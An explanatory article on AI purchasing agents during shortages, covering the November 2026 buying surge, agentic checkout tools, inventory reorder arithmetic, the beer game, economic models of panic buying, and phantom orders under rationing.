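# How AI purchasing agents should behave during shortages and panic buying

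## Purchasing agents, stocks and shortages

A purchasing agent is software that decides what, when and how much to buy for a firm or household, with little or no approval of each order. In ordinary times, an agent that buys too early or too much mostly wastes its client's money and shelf space. During a shortage, the same order can leave another buyer with nothing, and many such orders at once can deepen the shortage. How an agent should buy then depends partly on inventory arithmetic and partly on what a client may fairly take while others go short.

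### The buying surge of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, shoppers in several countries began to stock up on water, canned food, batteries and generators. The American warehouse chain Costco noticed the change toward the end of October. Twenty-one of the 26 high-priced generators on its website had sold out by the night of Sunday, November 15, according to *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which drew on a Mizuho Securities analyst's note. Survival Frog, a small seller of emergency food and radios, said its sales between October 27 and November 16 were up 450% on the weeks before, mostly from new customers. In Britain, local media reported that tinned-food sales at the supermarket chain Iceland briefly rose by 40%.

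The buying began just after a cluster of official warnings. On October 21 the US cybersecurity agency called for immediate repairs to PHP, software that runs nearly 70% of websites. On October 22 the British government launched "Be Ready", a campaign that urged families to keep three days of water, food and cash at home. Reports followed that the Pentagon wanted its major bases to be able to run on their own for 90 days. Much of the coverage tied the buying to a run of technology failures that began on November 12, when Microsoft's email service went down. The next day US regulators halted airline departures nationwide for more than four hours, and outages at JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and Apple Pay followed within days. The buying had started more than two weeks before the first of these failures, so they cannot have set it off, though they may well have kept it going.

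Rumours added to the panic buying. *Global disaster misinfo fuels panic-buying at chain stores* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times, reports that social media users linked the household advice to a coming world war, and that some in Australia cited a Red Cross interview as proof of a nationwide emergency order that did not exist. Similar rumours spread about Malaysia and South Korea, where governments had issued no new advice to stockpile. Other people blamed the outages on government plots, cyberattacks or rogue AI. According to Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026), Microsoft attributed its outage to a server problem and ruled out both an attack and out-of-control AI, while the US transportation secretary blamed the halted flights on a faulty router or botched contractor work during the replacement of old telephone lines.

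The surge was sharp in a few goods but hard to see in total sales. Costco's comparable US sales, excluding petrol, rose 8.1% in the four weeks to November 1, the same rate as over the first nine weeks of its fiscal year. They rose 8.7% in November, according to CFi.CN's *AI电网危机恐慌下 Stifel揭秘Costco销售大增* (2026), a brief Chinese market report. Analysts at the bank Stifel credited part of that growth to well-off members preparing for a power grid failure, and warned that it might not last. By comparison, US toilet paper sales on March 12, 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, were 734% higher than on the same day a year earlier.

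People did this buying. No report attributes any of it to AI agents, and the payment tool that OpenAI built for its agents reached its first users only on November 13, more than two weeks after the surge began. But an agent following the news and sales figures that month would have found sound official advice, invented emergency orders and a real run on generators at the same time, and would have had to decide what they meant for its client's next purchase.

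### Which agents buy, and how far they buy alone

The oldest purchasing agents are automatic reordering systems, which shops, hospitals and factories have used for decades. They contain no language model. They keep a running count of stock, forecast its use and send the supplier an order when the count falls below a set level. Once people have chosen the settings, routine orders can go out without anyone reading them, and a planner steps in only for exceptions, such as an unusually large quantity. Of the products on the market in late 2026, these systems fit the definition of a purchasing agent most closely.

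A newer kind of agent uses a language model to place a company's orders. The company gives the model access to stock records, forecasts and messages from suppliers, and the model proposes a quantity or submits the order itself. It can consider information that a fixed formula ignores, such as a news story about a port closure or a supplier's hint of trouble. The company decides how much the model can buy without approval, and a sensible arrangement is to let small orders through and send large ones to a human buyer. Payment systems for these agents were still unfinished in 2026. Visa and OpenAI announced in June that they would connect their systems, and according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), they said the setup "could eventually support" business invoices and coding agents that buy their own computing power. Most research on how these agents order uses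 simulated supply chains.

Shopping assistants for households have had more setbacks. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT, beginning with sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy. Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) described it as a challenge to Google. Walmart offered about 200,000 products through it from November, but shoppers there completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's own site, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026). OpenAI began to shut the feature down on March 4, 2026, according to the timeline in Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce*.

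Explanations of the failure differ. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says that the first version lacked flexibility and that merchants will now use their own checkouts. In Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026), people involved with the programme say that users researched products in ChatGPT but did not buy them there. Both explanations could be true, but the second is more relevant to how soon households will let agents do their shopping, because it describes what shoppers did when they could buy through ChatGPT.

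For some months ChatGPT went back to being mainly a place to compare products. Speakers at an industry panel in June 2026 said that customers still could not easily get an agent to complete a purchase (Kahn, 2026, *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*). They blamed security checks, missing standards and retailers that block outside agents. Nobody had settled who pays when an agent buys something its user did not intend.

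The replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, arrived on November 13, 2026, for adult subscribers of the ChatGPT Pro plan in the United States. It lets OpenAI's "dots", personal assistants introduced that September, pay with a user's credit card without seeing the card's details. The word "agent" can mislead here, because the tool "requires a security check for every purchase", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). At checkout the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the payment method, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) lists them, and then approves the order with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will in time hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026). Amazon stops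 outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in the week of the launch that it would block them from booking tickets.

So a dot that uses Wallet is not yet a purchasing agent in the strict sense, and true delegation by households was still rare at the end of 2026. It may come first for the goods people panic-buy. KION's *How AI shopping agents could change the way consumers buy everything online* reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley found AI-assisted buying most common in groceries and household supplies, and that the bank expects those categories to drive most of the growth in such buying over the next five years. The shop-software vendor Shopware produced the article and has some interest in the forecast.

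User approval also does little to protect other shoppers, because a fingerprint scan only confirms that the user wants the order, and in November 2026 the users themselves were buying generators. The spending limits that OpenAI has in mind would not do much for other shoppers either, because staples are cheap and a $100 limit leaves room for a hundred one-dollar cans.

### The order-up-to rule

An agent needs four quantities from inventory management to tell a sensible order from an excessive one. *Stock on hand* is what the client has now. The *supply line* is what the client has ordered but not yet received. *Lead time* is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. *Safety stock* is the amount a client keeps above expected use to cover surprises, such as a late delivery or a busy week.

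The order-up-to rule combines them:

order = target − (stock on hand + supply line − unfilled orders)

Unfilled orders are those the client's own customers are still waiting for. If the target is 20 units, with 6 on hand, 8 on the way and no unfilled orders, the agent orders 20 − (6 + 8) = 6. With none on hand, 8 on the way and unfilled orders for 3 units, it would order 20 − (0 + 8 − 3) = 15.

An agent that ignores the supply line counts only the 6 units on the shelf, compares them with the target of 20, and orders 14. That is 8 too many, because 8 units are already on the way. The correct order is 6. If nothing sells or arrives before the next review, an agent that ordered correctly will have 6 units on hand and 14 on the way, so it will order nothing. The agent that ignores the supply line will order another 14. It will then have 36 units coming, and when they arrive the client will own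 42, more than double the target. The longer the lead time, the more reviews go by before a delivery reveals the error.

The target comes from lead time and safety stock. Suppose a shop sells 4 units a week on average, reviews its stock weekly and waits three weeks for a delivery. Today's order has to keep it supplied until next week's order arrives in four weeks, so expected sales over that time are 4 × 4 = 16 units. A safety stock of 4 brings the target to 20. The protection those 4 units give depends on how much sales vary. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of 1.2 and one week's sales do not affect the next, the standard deviation over four weeks is 1.2 × √4 = 2.4. Four units is about 1.67 times that, which is enough for roughly 95% of four-week periods if sales follow a bell curve.

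With a fixed target, the agent orders what customers have bought since the last review. After last week's order, the shop's total, on hand and on the way, was 20. It is now 14, so customers must have bought 6, and the agent orders 6. The supplier therefore sees the same pattern of demand that the shop saw, one review later. Orders swing more than demand when the agent changes its target or miscounts its supply line. A conventional reordering system includes the supply line in its formula, but a language model working from a prompt may receive the stock count without the list of open orders, or may receive both and leave one out of the sum.

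### The beer game and the bullwhip ratio

The beer game is a standard way to study buyers who depend on one another like this. Jay Forrester, an engineer and management professor at MIT, invented it in the late 1950s. Four players each run one of four companies, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Customers buy beer from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler from the distributor and the distributor from the brewery, which brews its own supply. Each round stands for a week, in which a player receives any delivery that has arrived, fills orders as far as stock allows and carries unfilled orders forward. The player's only decision is how much to order.

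Delays make the game hard. In the usual version, an order takes a week or two to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two weeks to arrive. Each case of beer in stock costs half a dollar a week, each unfilled case costs a dollar, and the team tries to minimize the four companies' total cost. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customer demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight.

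People play the Beer Game badly. John Sterman, who has taught it at MIT for nearly 40 years, puts average costs at about ten times the optimum. *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* also describes a stricter test, in which Sterman and his colleagues removed every good reason to over-order. Customer demand never changed, and all the players knew this and knew that the others knew it. Prices were fixed. Each company had one supplier and each supplier had one customer, so no rival could get to the stock first. The best strategy was to order the same amount every week. Almost everyone ordered far more than they needed, and 22% placed orders more than 25 times as large as customer demand. Some players began by ordering slightly too much, which emptied their supplier's stock. Others then received less than they had ordered, panicked and ordered more.

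Sterman traces the impulse to hoard to old brain structures that produce fear. Software can over-order without fear, because an incomplete sum is enough to make it order 14 instead of 6. Researchers have since put language-model agents in the players' roles, and those agents have over-ordered too.

In most versions of the game the swings in orders grow as they travel from the retailer up to the brewery. This is the bullwhip effect, and its usual measure is the bullwhip ratio:

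bullwhip ratio = variance of orders ÷ variance of customer demand

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If customers buy 4, 6, 4 and 6 cases over four weeks, the mean is 5 and the variance is 1. If the retailer orders 2, 8, 2 and 8, the mean is still 5 but the variance is 9, so the ratio of order variance to demand variance is 9. A buyer that passes demand on unchanged, as the order-up-to rule does with a fixed target, has a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1 means that the buyer smooths demand.

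The measure has limitations that matter for shortages. It can't be calculated when demand is constant, as in Sterman's harsher test, because the variance of demand is then zero. In that case, the size of orders relative to demand is a better guide. The measure also doesn't separate panic buying from real need. When households or their agents stockpile in a scare, the shop records the surge as customer demand, which raises the denominator. A shop that passed the whole surge on to its wholesaler would still get a good score of 1. The ratio also doesn't measure who went without.

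### Buying ahead, taking less, or waiting

Several everyday words for buying in a shortage imply blame, so this section distinguishes them. *Stockpiling* is buying more than current use requires and keeping the rest for later. The term is neutral, and a British family that follows the government's "Be Ready" advice to store three days of water is stockpiling. *Hoarding* is stockpiling beyond reasonable need while others are going short, so filling a garage with bottled water isn't hoarding when every shop has plenty. Some laws set their own thresholds for hoarding. *Panic buying* is a surge of stockpiling by many buyers at once, set off by fear of a shortage. It can happen even if no single buyer takes an unreasonable amount.

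Buyers are poor judges of whether they are hoarding or just stocking up. Sterman recalls a wartime cartoon in which a shopper, caught by a store manager with dozens of cans, protests, "I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here!"

*Rationing* means limiting how much each buyer may take, whether the seller or the buyer's own agent sets the limit. *Deferring* means postponing a purchase, or giving up one's turn, so that more urgent needs come first.

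An agent that sees a shortage coming can buy ahead, take less or wait. For the shop with a target of 20, the ordinary order is 6 units. Buying ahead might mean ordering 14. This protects the client against a late delivery, but if the good is already scarce, the extra 8 units leave less for other buyers. Taking less means ordering perhaps 3 and using some of the safety stock kept for bad weeks. Waiting means ordering nothing for now. At 4 units a week, the 6 on the shelf will last a week and a half. If the 8 units on the way arrive within that time, the shop can wait a week without turning customers away, though its safety stock will shrink. If they are late, the shop will run out, and the skipped order will leave another gap in supply later.

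## How sensible individual buying makes a shortage worse

Buying ahead can be the right choice for each household and still leave many of them worse off. Economists have several models of how this happens, but they disagree about whether fear alone can empty the shelves or a real disruption has to come first. The answer affects how much a reassuring announcement can achieve.

### When a spare is worth buying

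Imagine a household that uses one pack of some essential good each week and has to decide whether to buy a second pack today. Call the chance of an empty shelf next week p, the loss from a week without the good L, and the cost of holding the spare h. The holding cost covers cupboard space, tied-up money and the risk of spoilage. It leaves out the price of the pack, because the household will use the pack sooner or later. Without a spare, the household loses p × L on average. With a spare, it pays h and avoids that loss. The spare is worth buying when

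p × L > h

Suppose going without a product would cost a household $20 and holding a spare costs $1. Buying the spare breaks even when the risk of going without is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. At a 4% risk, the expected loss is 80 cents, so the household should leave the spare on the shelf. At 10%, the expected loss is $2, so it should buy.

Essentials tend to pass this test easily, because L is high and h is low. For a medicine with an L of $1,000, any risk above one in a thousand justifies a spare. A second spare is harder to justify, since it helps only if the shelf is empty two weeks in a row. If the weeks are independent, the chance of that is p², so with the same L of $20 and h of $1, a second spare is worth buying only if the weekly risk exceeds 22%.

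*Stockpiling and Shortages* (Klumpp and Su, 2024) derives a more exact rule for a household that shops every week indefinitely. If the shelf is empty, the household pays to store its spare for another week before using it. With the same $20 and $1, this extra cost raises the thresholds to about 5.3% for one spare and 26% for two.

Both versions of the rule leave out the household that arrives later and finds the shelf empty. They also take p as given, though it depends partly on how many other households buy a spare.

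### A small shortfall among 100 households

Suppose 100 households each use one pack a week and keep none at home. Their only shop has 20 spare packs, and its weekly delivery falls from 100 packs to 90 for two weeks. If every household buys one pack a week, the shop sells 100 of its 110 packs in the first week. The remaining 10 and the next 90 are exactly enough for the second week, so nobody goes without. Deliveries return to 100 in the third week.

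Now suppose that 30 households hear about the short delivery and buy two packs each in the first week. Shoppers want 130 packs and the shop has 110, the same supply as before. If the 30 come early, they take 60 packs, 50 other households get one each, and 20 get none. (If everyone arrives in random order, about 15 get none.) In the second week the 30 households can use their spares, so only 70 households want a pack and 20 of the 90 delivered go unsold, even though 20 households went without the week before. The spares didn't help their owners either, because the shop had packs on the shelf by the time they used them.

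That calm second week is possible only if everyone goes back to buying as usual, and households that have just seen an empty shelf may well expect another. One shopper in five found nothing, four times the 5% threshold. Suppose all 100 households now want one pack to use and one to keep. In week 2, the 30 that already have a spare want one pack each and the other 70 want two, so they want 170 packs in total and the shop has 90. The table shows what happens from there, with shoppers arriving in random order from week 2.

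| Week | Packs on sale | Packs wanted | Shoppers who find nothing | Households that go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 130 | 20% | 20 |
| 2 | 90 | 170 | 47% | 33 |
| 3 | 100 | 147 | 32% | 15 |
| 4 | 100 | 132 | 24% | 8 |
| 5 | 100 | 124 | 20% | 5 |

Deliveries are back to normal from week 3, but the chance of finding none in the shop stays above 5% until week 20. For most of that time, a household that judges next week's risk by what it found in the shop last week will keep trying to hold a spare pack, and will be right to do so. By the time every household has a spare, they will have gone without for a combined 100 weeks, one week for each spare pack kept at home.

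Perfect foresight would prevent this. By week 20 the risk is below 5%, so nobody has a reason to buy a spare in week 19. If nobody does, the shop can serve everyone in week 19, so nobody needs to buy a spare in week 18. The same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so in week 1 all 100 households should buy one pack each. But this works only if each household trusts the others to reason the same way. If the others will buy spares next week, the shelf will run out, and it is sensible to buy one now. The over-ordering in Sterman's stricter version of the beer game suggests that people seldom have that much trust.

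### Can fear alone empty the shelves?

Panic buying is usually compared to a bank run. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit and pays withdrawals in the order people ask until its cash runs out. The bank is safe as long as depositors expect each other to leave their money in, but if they expect a run, each does best to join it, and even a sound bank can fail. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument in a 1983 model, in which the belief that others will run is enough to cause a run, even without bad news about the bank.

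Shops, like banks, serve whoever comes first, but a bank's cash runs out once, whereas a shop gets a new delivery every week. Klumpp and Su show that this difference can prevent stockpiling. The households in their model use one unit per period, store a limited number at a cost, pay a fixed price and cannot resell. When supply covers what households use, the model has only one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which no household would gain by changing its own, and in it nobody stockpiles. The proof resembles the argument about week 20. Stockpiling now makes sense only if shelves will be empty next week, which requires people to stockpile next week as well, and so on until no cupboard could hold it all, and households with full cupboards stop buying extra.

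Once supply falls short, even slightly, equilibria with stockpiling become possible, provided that storage is cheap enough. If every household tries to keep z units and supply covers a share m of weekly use, then in the long run the share of shoppers who find nothing is

(1 − m)^(1/z)

When supply falls 1% short and nobody stockpiles, one shopping trip in a hundred fails. If every household tries to keep two units at home, one trip in ten fails, and if every household tries to keep five, four in ten fail. In the long run households still go without only 1% of the time, because they use their stocks when a trip fails. Most of the harm comes earlier, while they are building up those stocks.

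Klumpp and Su work through a case in which supply falls short by 0.05%. If nobody stockpiles, a household misses one week's use every 38 years on average, and no household has a reason to start. But every household trying to keep six weeks' supply is also an equilibrium. If they all switch to that at once, 83.3% of shoppers find nothing in the first week, and more than 42% still find nothing a year later. Household welfare over a 13-week period drops by more than 27% at first, compared with 0.05% if nobody stockpiles.

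These figures show a possible outcome rather than a forecast. The 83.3% follows from assuming that every household tries to buy six units in the same week, when the shop has about one for each. Real households differ in how much they store and how quickly they react, and most real shortages end.

It is also uncertain how much the requirement of a real imbalance rules out. *A dynamic model of rational “panic buying”* (Noda and Teramoto, 2024) describes the American toilet paper shortage of 2020 as arising without any disruption of supply or rise in demand. If that is correct, Klumpp and Su's model cannot explain the best-known case of panic buying. Klumpp and Su reply, in effect, that demand did rise for the kind of toilet paper people use at home. Offices buy large rolls from specialist vendors, and nobody could quickly redirect those rolls to supermarkets when workers stayed home. In their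 model, a rise in demand has the same effect as a fall in supply.

Klumpp and Su are more convincing on this point, since a small shift from office to home use would be enough. But this makes their explanation hard to test, because many goods must be 0.05% short in some week and almost none sell out. They acknowledge this, and leave open what moves shoppers from one equilibrium to the other.

### When shopping is about to get harder

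In Noda and Teramoto's model, the spiral starts when households expect shopping to take more time and trouble. They calibrated the model to a Japanese survey of toilet paper purchases. In normal times, a household starts looking for more when it has about 2.4 weeks' supply left, and then buys enough to last 6 weeks. The shop holds 2.5 weeks of sales in stock. Households then hear that movement restrictions will begin in one week and that, for six weeks, shopping will take six times as much time and trouble. Production and use do not change.

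Immediately after the announcement, households want 11.5 weeks' supply and start looking for more when they have 5.5 weeks left. The share of households out shopping jumps from 10.9% to 88.1%, and at the worst point fewer than 15% of those who reach the shop find anything to buy. The share with none at home peaks at 2.8%, more than 50 times the normal level. Households' costs from shopping, storage and running out rise by 5.05%. The restrictions would have added only 0.85% if the shelves had stayed full, and the other 4.20% comes from households competing for the same stock.

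The size of that multiplier is less certain than its direction. In the 2021 version of the paper, *A Dynamic Model of Rational “Panic Buying”*, Noda and Teramoto found that competition among shoppers multiplied the loss more than tenfold. The 2024 version lowers the figure to more than fivefold.

The severity of the shortage depends heavily on how much warning households get. If restrictions begin without notice, households can't stock up while shopping is still easy, and the shortage is mild. With three weeks' notice, many households wait, because storing so much for so long costs too much. About two weeks' notice produces the worst shortage. Events in New York City fit the idea that people rush to buy before restrictions begin. The state confirmed its first Covid-19 case there on March 1, 2020, and imposed strict limits on movement after March 15, but toilet paper was already seriously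 short in the week ending March 14. Noda and Teramoto also note that nobody reported serious panic buying after the London bombings of July 2005 or in New York after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which came without warning. This is weaker evidence, because a terrorist attack differs from a pandemic in many other ways.

In this model, the time households spend searching for a shop slows the rush, because only a few can reach the shelf at any moment. Purchasing agents that check stock and order within minutes would remove much of that delay. But agents could also weaken the rush, because a lockdown doesn't make online orders harder to place. As long as deliveries continue, a household with an agent has less reason to stock up before a lockdown.

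A shortage can also occur before supply falls, or even if it never does. *A simple model of panic buying* (Schmidt, Westbrock and Hoegen, 2023) models consumers who know only that supply may fall in some future period. In the model, they stockpile beforehand to be safe, their purchases reinforce one another, and demand exceeds supply in several periods.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that stockpiling always reduces welfare in their model. In a real market, that depends on whether producers can respond. If factories have spare capacity in the months before a crisis, households can store packs without reducing what shops will have later. This is the argument for advice like Britain's to keep three days of supplies. Buying the same packs once they are scarce mostly takes them from other households. Klumpp and Su assume that supply never exceeds what households use, so in their model nobody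 can stockpile unless someone else goes without.

### Why expected price rises make people hurry

Noda and Teramoto's 2021 version gives a reason why legal limits on price increases can help in a shortage, although economists often object that they make shortages worse. When shops raise prices slowly, shoppers see the increases coming and buy early. A legal limit removes that reason to hurry. This applies only where shops would be slow to raise prices even without a limit, but many are. Noda and Teramoto cite research on past disasters in which American retailers held back even from increases the law allowed, partly to protect their reputations. The 2024 version leads to a similar conclusion, because letting the price climb steadily in response to demand made the stockpiling worse.

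Neither version tests the main argument for higher prices, which is that they attract extra supply, because deliveries in the model arrive at a fixed rate whatever the price. The result is therefore only about when people buy. A government price cap might still do harm if producers could quickly make more of the good.

Expecting a lower price can instead prevent a shortage, but only if the drop is large. Noda and Teramoto simulated a government that promises, on the day the restrictions are announced, to cut sales tax three weeks later. A promised cut of 16% barely changed how long the shortage lasted, but a cut of 20% prevented it.

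### When reassurance can work

The models also differ in the kind of problem households face. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, buying a spare is the best choice for each household whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. In a *coordination game*, a household does best to buy one pack if the others are buying one, and to buy a spare if they are buying spares. A credible message that others are staying calm can solve a coordination game, because it removes the reason to buy a spare. In a prisoner's dilemma, a household can believe the message and still want the spare, so only a limit on purchases or a change in costs will help.

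The bank run is a coordination game, and deposit insurance can prevent one without paying out anything. Klumpp and Su's model can be either kind of game, depending on the size of the shortfall. With L at $20 and h at $1, their conditions give the following ranges for a lasting shortfall:

- Below about 0.3% of weekly use, the only equilibrium is the one without stockpiling.
- Between about 0.3% and 5.3%, there are equilibria both with and without stockpiling. This is a coordination game, and every household does better if nobody stockpiles.
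- Above about 5.3%, a household wants a spare even if nobody else has one, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma.

In March 2020, Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte told shoppers that the country had enough toilet paper for ten years. Klumpp and Su treat statements like this as attempts to correct exaggerated beliefs about the shortage. Such a message can work when the true shortfall is in the middle range or below it. But if toilet paper had been 10% short for months, shoppers would have had good reason to buy a spare regardless of what Rutte said.

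Noda and Teramoto describe a coordination problem between people who shop at different times, but their model has only one equilibrium, and in practice the problem is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A household that expects six weeks of difficult shopping wants a larger stock even if the shelves are full, and a limit of four packs per purchase makes every household better off. People are stocking up to avoid shopping trips, so truthfully telling them that the factories are running normally would not help much, and a longer notice period would help more.

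In the situation that Schmidt and colleagues describe, the p × L rule suggests that if people think the risk of a supply cut is above the threshold, each household should buy a spare whatever the others do. If they think that risk is a little below the threshold, other households' purchases can raise the total risk above it, and reassurance might work.

A household that knows supplies are fine still has a reason to shop early if it suspects its neighbours don't know this, because it should then expect a rush. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied a market with two chances to buy before the good is needed. According to Klumpp and Su's summary of the results, panic buying becomes more likely when people are unsure what others believe about supply. A public announcement should therefore calm buyers more than the same facts sent to each of them privately, provided everyone knows that everyone has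 heard it. Likewise, a purchasing agent that a supplier has told there is plenty of stock still has a reason to order early if it cannot tell whether other agents have received the message.

### What household purchases show

Sales figures understate panic buying, because a shop cannot sell more than it has. In the first week of the 100-household example, shoppers wanted 30% more than usual, but the shop's sales rose by only 10%. American toilet paper sales in March 2020 were about 60% higher than a year earlier, and that figure may partly reflect how much the shops had in stock. Noda and Teramoto used the 60% figure to set the shop's stock in their model, so the model's agreement with that figure is not independent evidence that the model is right.

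Greek supermarkets' sales in the first three weeks of November 2026 were over €52 million higher than a year before, according to 24 ore's *Ankthi i krizës mbush karrocat* (2026). Ζώταλη's *Η «φρενίτιδα της κονσέρβας» γέμισε τα ταμεία των σούπερ μάρκετ* (2026) uses data from the market research firm NielsenIQ to describe a "frenzy" for canned food. These figures have a different limitation, because total sales don't show whether many households bought a few extra cans or a few households filled their cellars. In the 100-household example, one extra pack in each of 30 baskets was enough to leave others with nothing.

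Christopher Hansman and colleagues (2020) studied the global rice crisis of 2008 using American supermarkets' scanner data, which record each item as it passes the till. Shop prices were slow to respond to the fall in supply, so shoppers could expect them to rise. They bought early and stockpiled, as Noda and Teramoto's argument about prices would predict. Hansman and colleagues also found that people hoarded the rice mostly for their own use, which supports the assumption in both Klumpp and Su's model and Noda and Teramoto's that households do not resell.

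In a more recent project, Loreta Axhami of the University of Tirana and her colleagues compared what people say they will buy with what they do buy. They published the work in *Psychology & Marketing*, and Dolan (2026) describes it in *News about shortages only triggers stockpiling when shoppers start searching online*. They first asked 183 adults in Italy to read one of two invented news stories. People who read about a nationwide egg shortage, with a photo of nearly empty shelves, planned to buy 11.6 eggs on average, about a quarter more than the 9.2 planned by those who read that eggs were plentiful.

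The researchers then examined the loyalty card records of 500 randomly chosen shoppers at an Albanian supermarket chain from August 2019 to July 2024. They compared monthly changes in each person's basket size and number of visits with the amount of news and online searches about shortages. More news coverage was associated with larger baskets only in periods when people were also searching for information about shortages. Dolan reports nearly 3.3 million checkout transactions, but that would be about 110 per shopper every month, so the figure probably describes a larger set of records or counts items instead of visits.

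The finding fits the p × L rule, since a news story should change what people buy only if it convinces them that the risk is real, and searching is a sign that it has. But the Albanian data cannot show that searching causes stockpiling. Someone who finds no cooking oil at the shop may go home and look up the reason. The empty shelf would then explain both the search and the larger purchase on the next trip. Monthly figures are also too coarse to show the order of events in a panic that lasts a few days. Search data could also mislead designers of purchasing agents, because an agent may routinely look up stock levels every day, so a rise in searches by agents would not show that anyone is worried.

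Purchase records also omit the people who suffer most from a shortage, because shoppers who leave with nothing have no receipt. Household surveys give some idea of who they are. In the Japanese survey behind Noda and Teramoto's model, about 93% of households bought more toilet paper while they still had unopened rolls at home. Another 5 to 10% bought small amounts less than a week apart and kept little in reserve. When Noda and Teramoto added these frequent shoppers to their model, such households were more likely than others to run out once the good became scarce, and the threat of running out led to more hoarding.

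## Phantom orders: asking for more than is needed

A phantom order is an order for more than the buyer needs, placed to secure a bigger share of scarce supply. A household has to pay for everything it takes from a shop, but a firm can often order two packs from a supplier, expecting to receive one, and cancel any surplus later. Phantom orders hide real demand from suppliers, who plan production from the orders they receive.

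### The rationing game

The standard explanation comes from Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, who showed that calm, well-informed firms would still over-order in a shortage. They called this the rationing game and counted it among four causes of the bullwhip effect. (The others are forecasts that treat a jump in sales as a trend, orders placed in large batches, and changing prices.) In their model, retailers place orders before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If the orders add up to more than the output, the manufacturer divides it in proportion to them:

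buyer's share = supply × buyer's order ÷ total orders

Suppose a supplier has 80 units, which it divides in proportion to orders, and two buyers need 50 each. If both order 50, each gets 40. If one orders 100 instead, it gets about 53 and the honest buyer gets 27, which is 13 fewer than before. If the honest buyer then orders 100 as well, both are back at 40, and the supplier sees demand for 200 units when the real need is 100.

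The orders can keep rising past 100. A buyer has to order 83 units to receive 50 if its rival orders 50. The rival then has to order 139 to get 50, after which the first buyer has to order 231. Because there are only 80 units to share, at least one buyer always gets fewer than 50 and so has a reason to order more.

In Lee and colleagues' model, buyers limit their orders because supply may turn out to be ample, in which case they receive everything they asked for. Suppose the supplier is equally likely to have 80 units or plenty, a missing unit costs a buyer $5, and an unwanted one costs $1. If one buyer orders 100, the other's best response is also to order 100, so neither has a reason to change. Each is 10 units short half the time and has 50 too many the other half, at an average cost of $50. If both ordered only the 50 they need, the average cost would be $25. The phantom orders double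 the average cost without getting either buyer more units when supply is short.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an unwanted unit. When both buyers order 50, a buyer who orders one more gets about 0.4 of a unit more in a shortage, which is worth $2, and one unwanted unit if supply is ample. If a shortage and ample supply are equally likely, inflating the order pays only if the unwanted unit costs less than $2. A modest cancellation fee could therefore make honest orders the best choice for both. If buyers can cancel or return goods for free, they lose this reason not to inflate orders, and Lee and colleagues list free returns and generous cancellation among the causes of the problem.

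Real buyers are also unsure of their own demand. A retailer that can get as much as it wants should order enough to meet demand with a probability of

shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

which is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, with the costs above. Lee and colleagues proved that the order in the rationing game is at least this large, and strictly larger under mild conditions.

Buyers inflate their orders only when they expect a shortage. Their orders stay close to need when supply is ample and rise well above it when supply is tight, which raises the bullwhip ratio. The inflation also compounds along the supply chain, because retailers who fear their wholesaler will run short inflate their own orders. If retailers double their orders and the wholesaler doubles the total again, the factory receives orders for four times the real need.

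### How the allocation rule changes the incentive

An allocation rule is how a supplier divides scarce stock among its buyers. Changing the rule can remove the reward for a phantom order. The table shows how many units buyers A and B receive from a supply of 80 under three rules. For the last column, A made 60% of past sales and B made 40%.

| Orders (A, B) | In proportion to orders | Uniform | By past sales |
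|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 48, 32 |
| 100, 50 | 53, 27 | 40, 40 | 48, 32 |
| 100, 100 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 48, 32 |

Uniform allocation offers every buyer an equal share and gives whatever a buyer does not want to the others. If there are 80 units and A orders 20 while B orders 70, A gets 20 and B gets the remaining 60. B would still get 60 if it ordered 700, and A already has all it needs. Each buyer therefore does best to order its true need, whatever the other orders.

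That holds only if buyers care about nothing but their own supply. Liu studies two retailers that compete for the same customers, so each can also use an order to keep units from its rival. If 80 units are available, a retailer that needs 20 could order 40, leaving the other with 40 to sell instead of 60. A firm could also open a second account to collect a second share, which purchasing software might make very easy.

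Equal shares can be wasteful too. If a hospital needs 70 units and a small clinic needs 40, uniform allocation of 80 units gives each of them 40, which is all the clinic needs but little more than half of what the hospital needs. The supplier could give larger shares to buyers with more patients, but buyers would then have a reason to exaggerate their patient numbers. A similar trade-off applies to profits. *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (Cachon and Lariviere, 1999) proves that no rule that leads retailers to order honestly also maximizes their total profits.

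Lee and colleagues favoured dividing scarce goods by past sales, so that a buyer's current order has no effect on its current share. General Motors did this with its dealers, and Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments did it with fast-selling products. But Cachon and Lariviere objected that Lee and colleagues had neither tested the idea in a model nor considered how it might go wrong. In Cachon and Lariviere's own model, published in *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (1999), retailers push up their sales when demand is low to earn a larger share the next time goods are scarce.

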